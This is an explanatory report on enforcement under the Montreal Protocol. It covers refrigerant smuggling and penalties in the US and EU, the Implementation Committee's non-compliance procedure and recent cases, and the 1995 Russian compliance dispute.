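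American demand would have fallen even without policing as equipment aged. The cars that used CFC-12 all dated from before 1994. If owners scrapped an assumed 7 per cent of them each year, fewer than half would have been left after ten years. Converting a car to another refrigerant may also have been cheaper than the highest quotes suggest, since the Justice Department told the Los Angeles Times that it cost up to $300. The ageing of the cars explains a gradual decline through the 2000s, but it doesn't explain a sharp earlier one, because too many of them were still on the road in 1999.

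Around the turn of the century, the European Union deliberately cut demand by banning the sale and use of CFCs, apart from some essential uses. The ban also made policing easier, because finding CFC-12 on a dealer's shelf was now usually enough to show a violation, wherever it had come from.

Plant closures are the only one of these explanations that applies everywhere. Smugglers could move from Miami to Texas, or from Europe to India, because somebody was still making cheap CFCs. Russian production ended, and China agreed to close its plants by 2007, three years early, in return for money from the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' compliance costs. The timing fits this explanation, since the trade kept moving between markets until the cheap sources were gone, and then faded.

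Black-market prices would be a better test, because policing, licensing and plant closures should have raised them by restricting supply, while ageing equipment should have lowered them by reducing demand. Without a good price series for these years, the evidence shows at most that policing broke up the largest American importers, and that lower demand and plant closures caused most of the remaining decline in smuggling.

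### HCFCs and American allowances

Smuggling came back with HCFCs, the replacements for CFCs. HCFCs damage the ozone layer much less than CFCs do, but in 2007 the Parties agreed to speed up their phase-out too. The United States again issued allowances, and importing HCFC-22, the main HCFC refrigerant, without one was a crime. The Miami agencies started Operation Catch-22, which the U.S. Department of Justice describes as a successor to Cool Breeze.

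Investigators checked customs declarations against the EPA's list of allowances to find imports that no allowance covered. Their largest case concerned the Kroy Corporation of Miami, which had imported 418 tonnes worth almost $4 million. A court sentenced its director to 30 months in prison and ordered the forfeiture of $1.3 million. Another Miami importer received 18 months for bringing in 278 tonnes in the summer of 2007, according to *Miami man sentenced in illegal refrigerant smuggling operation* (2011), a press release from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

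Prosecutors also pursued buyers, which they had rarely done in the CFC cases. Mar-Cone Appliance Parts, a distributor that bought and sold 101 tonnes worth about $850,000, had to pay more than $1 million in fines and forfeitures. The U.S. Department of Justice's running total for Catch-22 was nearly a dozen convictions of people and companies at every level of the trade.

Punishment could take a long time. One man who smuggled about 310 tonnes in 2007 lived abroad after his indictment in 2012, and ACHR News reports that agents arrested him in Miami only in May 2022. A penalty that comes fifteen years after the crime, or that a smuggler can avoid by leaving the country, deters him much less than its size suggests.

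### HFCs and the European quota

HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs. They don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the Parties agreed in 2016 to phase them down. The European Union had already begun in 2015 by requiring companies to hold quota for the HFCs they put on the market. The quota is measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a gas that warms the climate more uses up more quota.

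Distributors' prices have risen about tenfold since then. Companies can sell quota to each other, so the scarcity rent has a visible price, which the Environmental Investigation Agency put at €16 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in mid-2025. A kilogram of R-404A, a common supermarket refrigerant, counts as 3.9 tonnes, so the quota for it cost about €62. Service companies paid €80 a kilogram for legal R-404A. Italian traders offered the gas to the agency's undercover investigators at an average of €38, which is less than the quota alone cost, so they could not have been buying quota.

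Estimates of the illegal share come mainly from groups with a stake in the issue. The European industry said in 2022 that it could be as much as 30 per cent of the market. The news service TRT World cites a 2021 Environmental Investigation Agency estimate of 20 to 30 per cent of legal trade, and says a later report by the agency did not revise it. The government of the German state of Hesse is a less partial source. Its 2019 survey of car repair shops found that about a quarter of the HFC-134a in use was illegal, and that more than two-thirds of the shops did not know whether quota covered the gas they had bought.

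They had little reason to know, because European law requires proof of quota only when the gas enters the Union. A smuggler who gets a truckload past a weak border post in Bulgaria or Romania can sell it anywhere in the single market. Germany has required documents at every later sale since 2021, but the Union as a whole has no such rule. Many smugglers are also licensed traders, who can mix gas above their quota with gas within it.

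The European Union strengthened its rules in 2024. Customs computers are supposed to check an importer's remaining quota in real time, although by February 2026 Belgium may have been the only country that had connected its system. Imports of reclaimed gas now also need quota, which removes the main advantage of falsely declaring gas as recycled, as smugglers did in the 1990s. Traders still sell new R-404A as reclaimed inside the Union, because the ban on servicing refrigeration equipment with R-404A exempts reclaimed gas until 2030.

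The penalties changed most. In 2020 a representative of Koura, an HFC producer, estimated that one shipment could earn €200,000 and that the fine could be as low as €5,000. Under the new rules the maximum fine in each member state must be at least five times the market value of the gas, and eight times for a repeat offence within five years. If every seizure also led to a fine of five times the value, the break-even condition would be

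(1 − p)s > c + 5ps, which is the same as p < (1 − c/s)/6

A representative of one Italian distributor told the investigators that €200,000 spent on cylinders would bring in nearly €500,000. If he meant sales revenue rather than profit, the ratio of cost to sales (c/s) is about 0.4, and seizure alone deters smuggling only if the chance of being caught is above 60 per cent. The fivefold fine lowers that threshold to 10 per cent, and to less than 7 per cent for repeat offenders.

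European authorities may already seize that much, though the range of estimates is wide. They seized about 250 tonnes of HFCs in 2023 and 670 tonnes in 2024. If the mix of gases was the same as in earlier seizures, the 2024 total was equivalent to about 1.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The 2021 estimate put illegal trade at up to 30 million tonnes, and 1.9 million is 6 per cent of that. If illegal trade has instead shrunk with the quota, to 20 or 30 per cent of about 43 million tonnes, authorities seized 15 to 22 per cent of it. In that case the weak point is the fine, because five times the value is only a maximum and courts can impose less.

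### Seizures and prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

Large seizures have continued. Spanish tax officials seized 53 tonnes of refrigerant and nearly €1 million in cash in October 2025. EFCTC, a trade body for the makers of these gases, reports in its *Illegal Trade Round-up* (2026) that Spain seized another 48 tonnes in December and Italy 24 tonnes in February 2026. iefimerida's *Ελεγκτές της ΑΑΔΕ κατέσχεσαν σχεδόν 1300 φιάλες παράνομου ψυκτικού υγρού φρέον* (2026) reports that Greek customs officers found 1,000 cylinders of R-404A under plasterboard on a Turkish truck on 7 August and valued the haul at €884,400.

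International operations give broader totals, but some seizures may be counted in more than one of them. Fakti.bg's *Customs officials seize more than 4.4 tonnes of fluorinated gases* reports the latest total, from the World Customs Organization's yearly Demeter campaign.

| Operation | Seized | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Demeter, 2024 | about 345 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances and HFCs | Environmental Investigation Agency |
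| Demeter, 2025 | 168 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances and HFCs | EFCTC |
| Custos Viridis, 2025, led by Europol | 398 tonnes of fluorinated gases | EFCTC |
| Demeter, 2026 | 102 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances | Fakti.bg |

The fall in the Demeter figures doesn't show that smuggling is shrinking, because the totals depend on where officers look and the 2026 figure may leave out HFCs. Undercover buyers still find sellers easily. Reporters contacted 65 companies on the trading sites Alibaba and Made-in-China for Journalismfund Europe's *The Online Market for Super-Pollutant Gases*, published in November 2026. About 80 per cent of those that replied were willing to ship disposable cylinders, which the European Union has banned since 2007.

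Criminal cases are becoming more common in Europe. Police in Greece, Spain and Bulgaria have broken up smuggling groups, with ten arrests in one Spanish case. A European directive required all member states to make illegal trade in these gases a criminal offence in national law by 21 May 2026, though EFCTC notes that the process was not complete by then.

The United States began its own HFC phase-down with allowances and a new task force, set up in 2021 before a large black market had formed. In its first year the task force stopped imports equivalent to almost 900,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The EPA also cancelled allowances for more than 5 million tonnes over suspected violations, a penalty that costs a company more as allowances become scarcer. Sentences for small smugglers remain light. In February 2025 a court sentenced a San Diego man to time served and $1,500 in restitution for conspiring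 to import and sell HFCs and HCFCs illegally, according to Refindustry's *EIA Highlights Online Sales of Illegal Refrigerants in U.S. Smuggling Case* (2025). Gray's *HVAC Industry Warns of Counterfeit Refrigerants Entering U.S. Supply Chain* reported in June 2026 that illegal gas was also turning up in imitations of trusted brands.

The European HFC quota will fall by almost half in 2027, from about 43 to 22 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while most of the supermarket refrigeration systems that need the gases are still running. If the price doubled and smugglers' costs stayed the same, the seizure rate needed to deter them would rise from 60 to 80 per cent without a fine. With the fivefold fine, it would rise only from 10 to about 13 per cent, because the fine grows with the price of the gas.

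## How does the non-compliance procedure work?

Customs officers and prosecutors can punish a trader, but no court can try a government for making or importing more than its limit. The Parties deal with such governments through the Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure. The Implementation Committee, made up of ten states, examines each case, and the Meeting of the Parties decides what to do.

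### Why did the 1987 treaty leave it out?

The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol expected some states to miss their limits. The United States proposed an elaborate procedure for handling this, but only late in the talks, and some European delegates suspected that the proposal was a tactic to clutter the agenda. The political scientist David Victor writes in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (1996) that the negotiators lacked both the time and the consensus to settle the details. They therefore wrote a short, loosely worded Article 8 that left the Parties to work out the procedure later.

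In 1989 the first Meeting of the Parties asked a group of legal experts to draft the procedure. They had no particular treaty as a model and started from what the procedure would have to do. The Parties adopted their draft in 1990, with a committee of five, but only as an interim measure, because Norway and some others wanted a tougher system. The experts then resumed work on a stronger version.

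The new committee first met in December 1990, according to *Recommendations of the Implementation Committee of the Montreal Protocol (1990-2000)* (2002), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosts the treaty's secretariat. The committee did so little in its first two years that the experts learned almost nothing from it. In 1992 the Parties adopted the final procedure, which gave the committee ten members and listed possible responses to a breach.

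### From a suspected breach to a decision

A formal case can start in three ways. A Party that doubts another Party's compliance can complain to the secretariat and supply evidence. The secretariat can report a possible breach it notices in its own work. A Party can also report itself if it finds it cannot comply. Up to the end of 1995, when Victor's study ends, no government had accused another and the secretariat was very reluctant to accuse anyone. The only formal cases came from Russia and the four other countries that reported themselves that year.

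The Committee can take up a matter without a formal complaint, and most cases begin this way. Every Party must report each year how much of each controlled substance it made, imported and exported. The secretariat compares these figures with the Party's limits, writes to governments that have exceeded them or have not reported, and takes unresolved cases to the Committee, which usually meets twice a year.

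The Committee's members represent their governments and serve for two years, or four if the Parties reappoint them. They can ask a Party for an explanation or invite it to send a representative, but they cannot compel it to come. They may gather information inside a country only at its invitation. In July 2026 a secretariat official told the members that, as far as he knew, the Committee had never gathered information this way, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). The Committee publishes a report of each meeting, but outsiders have little access otherwise. In 1995 it turned away an environmental group on the grounds that the group's presence could limit frank discussion.

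After the discussion, the Committee makes a recommendation, and in serious cases it attaches a draft decision for the Meeting of the Parties. Members whose own country is involved take no part in drafting it. Only the Meeting can impose consequences. Up to 1995 it adopted the Committee's recommendations mostly intact. The one significant exception concerned Russian exports.

In 1992 the Parties also agreed an "indicative list" of measures that the Meeting may take, in three classes:

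- class A: assistance, such as money or technical help
- class B: cautions
- class C: suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, such as the right to trade in a controlled substance

The Meeting can choose any measure on the list or combine several, and no breach triggers one automatically. A country that loses its trading rights under class C is in much the same position as a non-Party under Article 4.

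### Sixteen invitations and one threat

In its early years the Committee dealt mostly with missing data. Nobody can calculate a country's limits until it has reported its base-year figures, and in 1994, 51 developing countries and nine others were overdue in reporting theirs. The Committee invited the governments with the worst records to come and explain themselves.

| | 1993 | 1994 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
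| Parties invited | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Parties that sent somebody | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Parties that supplied the data at the meeting or shortly before | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Two countries received invitations in both years, so the sixteen cases involved fourteen countries. Victor thinks the invitations gave governments a deadline and some fear of embarrassment, which was enough where the figures were easy to produce. He gives more credit to the Multilateral Fund, which paid for collecting the figures. By 1995 every developing country with a long-standing programme from the Fund had reported its base-year data.

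The Committee made only one real threat, against Mauritania. In 1994 the Parties had agreed to stop the Fund's payments to any country that had not reported its base-year data within a year of the Fund approving its programme and paying for staff and training. Mauritania persistently failed to report, and the Committee recommended withdrawing its Article 5 status, which would have ended its access to the Fund's money and to later deadlines. Mauritania sent the data within days, just before the Meeting of the Parties was due to decide.

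The threat worked quickly, but Mauritania only had to produce numbers, which could be estimates, rather than close a factory. The penalty also applied only to base-year data. Governments that sent their annual reports late risked no penalty, and in 1995 about half of the Parties had still not reported for 1993.

Annual reporting has since become almost complete. By July 2026, every Party had reported for all years up to 2023, and only Armenia had not reported for 2024.

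### Unchecked figures and illegal trade

Victor found that the Committee paid little attention to whether the reported figures were true. The secretariat wrote to governments whose numbers looked unreasonable, but it told the Committee only about missing data. No Party had formally questioned another's figures, and the Committee had never used its power to check them.

Two cases from 1995 show how much the procedure relied on what governments reported. Kuwait and Lebanon had both reported consumption per head above the limit for Article 5 countries, so they stood to lose their aid and their later deadlines. Kuwait then said one of its figures contained a typing error, and Lebanon disputed the United Nations' estimate of its population. Each correction brought the country under the limit. In Lebanon's case, the Committee advised that the government's own figures must be used. Both corrections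 may have been accurate, but the Committee did not verify them.

The Committee also did not act on illegal trade. It knew that American customs officers had found new CFCs with papers describing them as recycled, but it considered this a matter for national authorities, and Victor agreed that the Committee could do little to help. Smuggled CFCs do not appear in the importing country's official consumption figures, so a government can report full compliance while garages in the country use them. The United States was on course to comply according to its official figures while smugglers were bringing in thousands of tonnes a year.

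The Committee now examines one kind of figure closely, the base-year data that a Party asks to change. The Party must support its request with documents such as invoices, customs records and surveys. A higher base-year figure raises the limit for every later year, so governments have a motive to ask for one. Armenia wants to raise its HFC figure by 56 per cent, and the Committee has found its evidence insufficient at every meeting since the first request. Mali wants an increase of 273.5 per cent and had only signed declarations from importers to support it. Belize asked for a reduction because a unit conversion error had made its 2021 figure ten times too high, and the Committee recommended approval.

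Countries do not have to attach such documents to their annual reports. The secretariat can compare one country's exports with another's imports, but a banned chemical that a plant makes in secret and sells domestically appears in neither set of figures. This is partly why the hidden production of CFC-11 in the 2010s was discovered outside the procedure.

### Action plans and the standard warning

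When a Party has clearly exceeded a limit, the Meeting of the Parties now usually asks it for an action plan with a ceiling for each year until it is back within the treaty's limits. The Meeting then writes those ceilings into a decision. For example, in 2024 Saint Vincent and the Grenadines consumed HFCs equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a limit of 25,280. It first proposed to return to compliance by 2035, but the Parties rejected that as too slow. Under its revised plan it may consume up to 36,002 tonnes in 2026 and must keep to the treaty's limit from 2027.

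The plan thus allows a ceiling 42 per cent above the treaty's limit for one year. As long as the country is working towards and meeting its targets, the other Parties treat it as a "party in good standing", and it stays eligible for aid under class A. According to the draft decision, the Multilateral Fund has approved about $2.1 million for Saint Vincent over the years.

In the same decision, the Parties caution the country under class B, in wording they repeat almost unchanged from case to case. They warn that if the country fails to return to compliance, they will consider class C measures, which may include stopping supplies of the substance so that exporting countries do not contribute to the breach. The warning is serious for a country like Saint Vincent that has to import its refrigerants, but a country that makes its own could keep producing for its home market.

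Israel received the same draft wording after reporting itself. During the war in Gaza, an emergency order lifted its import limits on HCFCs for defence and medical equipment, and in 2024 the country consumed 4.33 weighted tonnes against a limit of 1.60. Its consumption fell to 0.47 tonnes in 2025. The Committee still included the warning and a clause on continued international assistance, which can have little relevance to Israel because it is not an Article 5 country. The Committee forwarded both drafts to the Meeting of the Parties scheduled for Kigali on 2–6 November 2026 (dates from UNEP's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties*, 2026).

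### The caseload in 2025 and 2026

Most of the Committee's current cases concern HFCs and small economies. The table gives the figures that brought five countries before it, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Party | Reported consumption | Limit | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 1,773,126 | 399,935 | wants a higher base-year figure |
| Zambia | 857,857 | 699,513 | corrected its data; case closed |
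| Tajikistan | 457,613 | 424,270 | has submitted no action plan |
| Cabo Verde | 108,546 | 38,791 | has not replied to the secretariat |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 45,975 | 25,280 | within its limit in 2025; new plan |

Zambia had counted some refrigerants twice, once as mixtures and once as their separate ingredients. Such mistakes are common. Six of the possible breaches that the secretariat had identified earlier, including Zambia's, were resolved when governments corrected their data. Two more were resolved when the Parties revised the countries' base-year figures.

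The Committee's four open cases add up to an excess of about 1.5 million tonnes. Illegal HFC trade in the European Union is probably several times larger, but none of the cases concerns it.

Other cases are about paperwork. San Marino, for example, should have reported by July 2021 that it had set up a licensing system for HFCs. It has not answered the secretariat's letters about this, although the official who receives them sends in the country's data every year. Six countries, including Mauritania, have missed the deadline for their HFC base-year figures. Two of the six, Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia, sit on the Committee and had to leave the room for that discussion.

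Seats on the Committee have become contentious. In November 2025, a dispute over the nomination for an Eastern European seat delayed the end of the Meeting of the Parties in Nairobi, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on United Nations talks. The Committee was five members short until UNEP convened an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok on 14 July 2026 to fill the seats (UNEP, 2026).

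### North Korea and the first suspension

The Nairobi meeting also used class C for the first time since the Parties agreed the list in 1992, against North Korea, which makes HCFCs and has Article 5 status. In 2020 North Korea had submitted an action plan to return to compliance by 2023. The Parties accepted the plan in *Decision XXXII/6* and kept the country eligible for aid under class A, but made the plan subject to the Security Council's sanctions.

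North Korea exceeded its ceilings in three of the next four years. The table shows the figures it reported, in weighted tonnes, from UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/12*.

| Year | Production | Ceiling | Consumption | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 | 24.80 | 58.03 | 58.00 |
| 2023 | 24.77 | 0 | 57.76 | 33.20 |
| 2024 | 21.61 | 17.9 | 51.43 | 50.7 |

After three cautions and repeated requests for an explanation, the Parties suspended all HCFC trade between North Korea and the other Parties. They described the suspension as a way "to assist" the country in returning to compliance. It will last until North Korea's own data show that the country is back within its limits, unless the Parties decide otherwise.

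The Parties therefore based their harshest measure on figures that North Korea itself had supplied. For 2021 it reported producing 0.01 tonnes over its limit, which a government intent on cheating would probably not have admitted. Its figures for 2024 imply net imports of 29.82 tonnes (consumption of 51.43 minus production of 21.61). Yet the secretariat told the Committee that no Party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021. Either some exporters did not report their sales or North Korea's figures are wrong. If smugglers supplied the HCFCs, a ban on legal trade would not stop them.

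North Korea called the suspension "wholly unacceptable". It said that its plan had depended on technical and financial help, which Security Council sanctions had cut off. The UN agencies confirmed that all their HCFC projects there had stopped because of the sanctions, which the secretariat has no power to lift. In July 2026 the Committee settled for asking North Korea to keep open a reliable channel of communication, and for looking into an online workshop.

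### Did agreeing on enforcement late make it weak?

Victor blames the procedure's limits on the order of the negotiations. Article 4's trade bans had pushed many states to join before they knew how they would comply, and the treaty did not let them opt out of particular obligations. States that feared missing their deadlines had reason to resist a procedure that might punish them, and the Parties could not adopt one without broad agreement. Latin American governments were suspicious of a strict system. The United States lost interest in one after 1990, because it was in a dispute over payments to the Multilateral Fund and did not want the Committee to find it in breach. The experts had instructions to produce something stronger, but the toughest measures they could agree on were those in the indicative list.

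In *Enforcing International Law* (1999), Victor adds that states' good record of complying with environmental treaties is weak evidence that soft enforcement works, because most of these treaties asked governments to do little more than they were already doing.

The dates only partly fit Victor's argument. The Parties adopted the interim procedure in 1990, at the meeting where they agreed to end CFC production, and the final procedure in 1992, at the meeting where they brought the deadline forward. The strictest obligations and the soft procedure therefore arrived together, as Victor partly acknowledges. How strict the procedure was probably mattered more than whether it came before or after the obligations. If the 1987 treaty had included automatic penalties, states that doubted they could comply might have refused the steeper cuts that followed.

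*The New Sovereignty* (1995), by the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, is the best-known defence of the soft approach. It argues that states usually break treaties because they lack money, staff or time, or because the rules are unclear, and seldom because they have calculated that cheating would benefit them. If so, help and persistent questions will achieve more than punishment, and governments that do not fear punishment will report their own problems.

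Most of the Committee's cases support this view. Zambia needed better bookkeeping, Mali says it lost commercial records because of insecurity, and the sixteen early cases mostly involved governments struggling to collect data. But a committee that relies on self-reporting will mainly see governments that are willing to report, and deliberate cheats may never come before it. Victor replies that persuasion works when compliance is cheap but needs a threat behind it when compliance is costly. His example is Mauritania, although what the Committee asked of Mauritania was also cheap.

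Victor also predicted in 1996 that the indicative list would never affect how states behave. The Parties have since used the list far more than he expected, and class B cautions are now routine. The evidence that it changes behaviour is weaker. Saint Vincent restricted its imports in January 2025, ten months before the Parties found it in breach, and Israel's consumption fell before the Committee had drafted a warning. North Korea, the only country to have suffered class C measures, says it cannot comply. None of these countries had a large chemical industry to lose, unlike Russia when its case reached the Committee in 1995.

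## What happened when Russia and four other countries could not meet the 1996 deadline?

The Implementation Committee received its first formal cases in 1995. The hardest concerned Russia, the only major CFC producer in the former Soviet Union. Jacob Werksman's *Compliance and Transition* (1996) cites a Russian statement that plants in Russia made 110,000 of the 125,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances that the Soviet Union produced in 1990. Russia was also the main supplier to at least 20 countries with economies in transition, the former communist states moving to a market economy.

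Russia reported that it had stayed within its limits up to 1995, but the government admitted that this was only because the economy had collapsed and factories were making less. The factories that used CFCs had not switched to alternatives. From January 1996, Russia would have to restrict its industry, import expensive substitutes or break the treaty.

### How a plea for more time became a non-compliance case

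Russia first warned the other Parties at their yearly meeting in October 1994. In May 1995 it said in a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine that they might not be able to meet their obligations. The Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, then sent a letter. His government had just issued Decree 566, which listed first measures for carrying out the treaty, including the first strict controls on trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between former Soviet republics.

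Victor reports that the five countries meant to ask the Meeting of the Parties directly for a special five-year grace period, but their request went to the Committee. On 25 August 1995 the Committee decided to treat the statement and Chernomyrdin's letter as the five countries' report of their own non-compliance. Russia had not described the documents that way, but it did not resist.

This meant the five countries had to explain why they couldn't comply and show how they would, as any country that reports itself must. A request for more time would have left the other governments only a yes-or-no decision, and more than a hundred of them would have argued over it. The Committee could also consider the five cases separately, and they turned out to have little in common.

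Russia and Bulgaria were themselves members of the Committee and attended the August meeting. Only Russia, of the five countries, had not reported its data. Its representative said the figures were scattered among several agencies, and that trade figures from before 1994 would cover the whole former Soviet Union. The Committee replied that the treaty allowed estimates where exact figures were missing.

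According to UNEP's record of the meeting, the Committee called Decree 566 a first step but not enough to base a recommendation on. It asked Russia for production and consumption figures, a list of recycling plants and a schedule for returning to compliance. Russia promised more information by 10 October. The Committee also warned that it might recommend restricting trade in both new and recycled substances between Russia and other industrialised countries.

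A working group of technical experts advised the Committee on all five countries. Its chair, Lambert Kuijpers, expected Russia, Belarus and Ukraine to be about four years late, and Bulgaria and Poland about two. According to Werksman, the group could also visit countries to collect data without attracting much attention, while visits by the Committee would have been more controversial.

### What Russia asked for, and on what grounds

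In December 1995, Russia's environment minister asked the Parties in Vienna for up to five more years, financial and technical help, and no new restrictions on Russian exports.

The minister said that the Soviet Union had ratified the Montreal Protocol and Russia had not. Werksman calls this somewhat inaccurate. When a state breaks up, treaty duties tied to a territory usually pass to the state that takes responsibility for that territory. Russia had also ratified the treaty's 1990 amendment in its own name, within a month of the Soviet Union's dissolution. The break-up made it harder to reconstruct old trade figures, and the Committee later asked the secretariat to consult the United Nations' lawyers about the status of the former Soviet states. But the Committee never accepted that Russia had inherited a weaker obligation.

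The minister also called the Soviet collapse "beyond doubt a case of force majeure", meaning an event outside a state's control that excuses it from a duty. Werksman relates this claim to two rules of treaty law, one for when a duty has become impossible to perform and one for when the circumstances in which states made a treaty have fundamentally changed. He thinks judges and scholars disagree too much for anyone to say whether either rule would have excused Russia.

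The facts did not support the argument well. The collapse had helped Russia comply by cutting CFC production. It had also left Russia short of money to convert its factories, but that made compliance expensive but not impossible. Russia never developed the argument, and the Committee never ruled on it. Werksman concludes that Russia used the argument to win sympathy and make other governments uneasy, since Russia showed no wish to leave the treaty.

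Russia's third argument was that newer treaties treated transition economies as a special group. The 1992 climate convention allowed them "a certain degree of flexibility", including some choice of base year, and exempted them from paying for other countries. Russia suggested a similar status under the Montreal Protocol but never proposed an amendment. Werksman agrees that the newer treaties made more allowance for these countries, but he doesn't think this principle carried over to an older treaty that lacked it. The other Parties largely ignored the suggestion.

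Russia had a stronger argument about money. As an industrialised country, it had to pay into the Multilateral Fund and could not draw on it, even though by some measures its income per head was lower than that of Brazil, which could. By April 1996 Russia owed the Fund more than $54 million, yet the Parties had given it a seat on the Fund's Executive Committee for that year. Russia also weakened its claim to be treated like a developing country by lobbying at the same time to join the OECD, a group of richer nations.

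The Parties never formally answered the request for more time. The Committee said the treaty did not let it extend one country's deadline, and left the matter to the Meeting of the Parties. The Meeting set no new date, but it accepted that Russia's phase-out would be gradual and run well beyond 1996. Russia got much of the time it wanted, but without the legal right to it. Each year after the deadline would count as a breach, and other countries could not cite the case as a precedent for an extension.

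The technical experts had considered leaving Russia alone. They thought this might speed up the phase-out, because firms that relied on CFCs would go bankrupt. But thousands of people across the region could have lost their jobs, and the Parties had helped other countries in difficulty.

### What did Decision VII/18 demand?

The Committee and Russia met again shortly before the Vienna meeting of 5 to 7 December. They agreed on most of a draft decision but not on its paragraphs about monitoring and trade, according to UNEP's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995). The Committee sent the draft forward anyway, and the Parties adopted an amended version on the last day.

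The final text, UNEP's *Decision VII/18*, records that Russia was in compliance in 1995 and that the Parties expected it to be in breach in 1996. It also records Russia's promise to supply more information on four points:

- the government's political commitment to the phase-out plan
- the money, institutions and administration behind the plan for each industry
- the steps by which Russia would gradually carry out the plan
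- enforcement, especially of the trade rules

Russia had until the end of January 1996 to send the details, and the Committee would examine them by the end of March.

The Parties recommended that donors consider helping Russia, subject to conditions. Russia had to report every year on its progress against its own schedule. If questions arose about its reports or actions, Russia would have to settle them with the Committee to receive payments.

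The Meeting of the Parties did not control this money, most of which would come from the GEF, a separate fund with its own council. But the GEF had told the Committee that it was waiting for advice on Russia's plans before going ahead with a project, so the Committee, which could only make recommendations, now had a say in when Russia was paid. Victor adds that the prospect of GEF money was one reason the five countries' reports on themselves were not entirely voluntary.

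The condition's effectiveness depended on the quality of the Committee's information. Russia did not report its full base-year data until after the case had begun. Some observers believed that it was already breaking the ban on halons, a group of fire-fighting chemicals, though its figures showed otherwise. Victor writes that many observers privately doubted the Russian data, but nobody had an independent way to check them.

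### Did the decision ban Russian exports?

The paragraph on exports is the most disputed part of the decision. In it, the Parties "allow" Russia to export controlled substances to industrialised Parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics including Belarus and Ukraine. Russia in turn had to ensure that nobody re-exported them from the CIS to any other Party. The paragraph contains no explicit ban on Russian sales to other buyers.

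The Parties used much clearer language for Ukraine. In UNEP's *Decision VII/19*, Ukraine "has agreed not to export" any new, recycled or recovered controlled substance to industrialised Parties outside the CIS, and those Parties "shall not import" any from Ukraine. Belarus accepted the same terms.

| Destination | Belarus and Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialised Parties in the CIS | no restriction | exports allowed |
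| Other industrialised Parties | exports and imports banned | not mentioned |
| Article 5 countries | not mentioned | exports to be reported |
| Any Party, by re-export from the CIS | not mentioned | Russia to prevent it |

The two countries under an explicit ban made no CFCs. Russia, the one large producer, was given only a permission, from which a reader had to infer a ban. Werksman therefore doubts whether the Parties had imposed any ban. Victor also finds the wording ambiguous, and notes that it does not explicitly stop Russia from selling directly to developing countries for their "basic domestic needs".

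The reporting rules support Victor's reading. Russia had to report its trade with Article 5 countries so that the Committee could check whether it was producing more for them than the treaty allowed. The Parties probably would not have asked for this if they thought they had just banned the trade.

The vague wording came from an attempt to make the ban stricter. Under the Committee's draft, Russia would have agreed not to sell to industrialised Parties outside the CIS. On the last day, the Philippines proposed changes on behalf of the developing countries. Malaysia said the aim was to stop re-exports of Russian goods. Werksman and Victor also point to a commercial motive. Some developing countries made CFCs and competed with Russia for customers in the developing world, and according to Werksman they had wanted to shut Russia out of that market. Competition can't be the whole explanation,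 since the United States also supported the changes.

The developing countries wanted the same changes in the decisions on Belarus and Ukraine. But the Parties had adopted those two decisions the day before, and the president of the meeting refused to reopen them. This is one reason the three texts differ.

Even an explicit ban would have left a large trade within the CIS open. Technical experts had advised against cutting off Russia's neighbours, because those countries might turn to the black market or to idle plants in countries outside the treaty, such as Tajikistan. The permission for sales within the CIS went further than the treaty, because Belarus and Ukraine were not supposed to consume new CFCs from 1996 and would be in breach if they bought them from Russia.

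The treaty already required industrialised countries outside the CIS to stop importing new CFCs for ordinary uses, so a ban would have mattered most for recycled CFCs, which they could still import legally. Russia had planned to recover and recycle used CFCs and sell them for hard currency, and smugglers often declared new Russian CFCs as recycled. If importing countries read the decision as a ban, their customs officers could turn away Russian CFCs without checking whether they were really recycled. Victor thought these import controls might matter more than anything Russia did, because Russia's own export controls were so lax.

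Russia had more money at stake in whether it could still sell to developing countries. If its 1986 output was close to the 110,000 tonnes of 1990, the 15 per cent allowance for these countries would have let it sell them about 16,500 tonnes a year, worth about $33 million at the Chinese price of around 1997. Werksman found Russia's anger out of proportion to the trade it stood to lose, which is fair if these sales remained legal.

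### Adopting a decision "by consensus" over Russia's objection

Russia objected in Vienna that the Parties had gone straight to the harshest measure on the indicative list. It argued that they should have started with assistance (class A), then issued a caution (class B), and suspended trading rights (class C) only as a last resort. The draft did not contain a caution.

The list does not require the Parties to follow that order. They had not skipped the first step either, because the decision also recommended assistance, although the money was conditional and Russia did not yet have most of it. Russia had a stronger argument when it called the restriction a sanction. Werksman finds only one possible legal basis for a ban, which is that the Parties had used class C to suspend Russia's right to trade and were treating it as a non-Party for trade purposes.

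He also suggests objections that Russia could have raised but did not. The deadline was still more than three weeks away, so nobody had yet found Russia in breach. The restriction covered every substance controlled under the treaty, including some added by a 1992 amendment that Russia had not ratified. Russia would also have to answer for what traders did in other countries.

Russia asked the Parties to delete the two disputed paragraphs, replace the one on exports with its own wording, and put the matter to a vote. Brazil asked how the meeting should proceed. The secretariat answered that when only one Party objected to a decision, the practice was to adopt it by consensus and record the objection in the report. Australia strongly supported this, and the Parties adopted the decision "by consensus" without voting.

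Werksman calls this rule "consensus minus one". He found only one earlier use, in 1994, when Japan had reservations about giving the Multilateral Fund legal personality. That was a technical matter, whereas the Russian decision singled out a country for breaking the rules. If consensus had required Russia's agreement, Russia could have vetoed the measures against it. World trade law had this defect until the mid-1990s, when governments ended a losing country's right to block a ruling.

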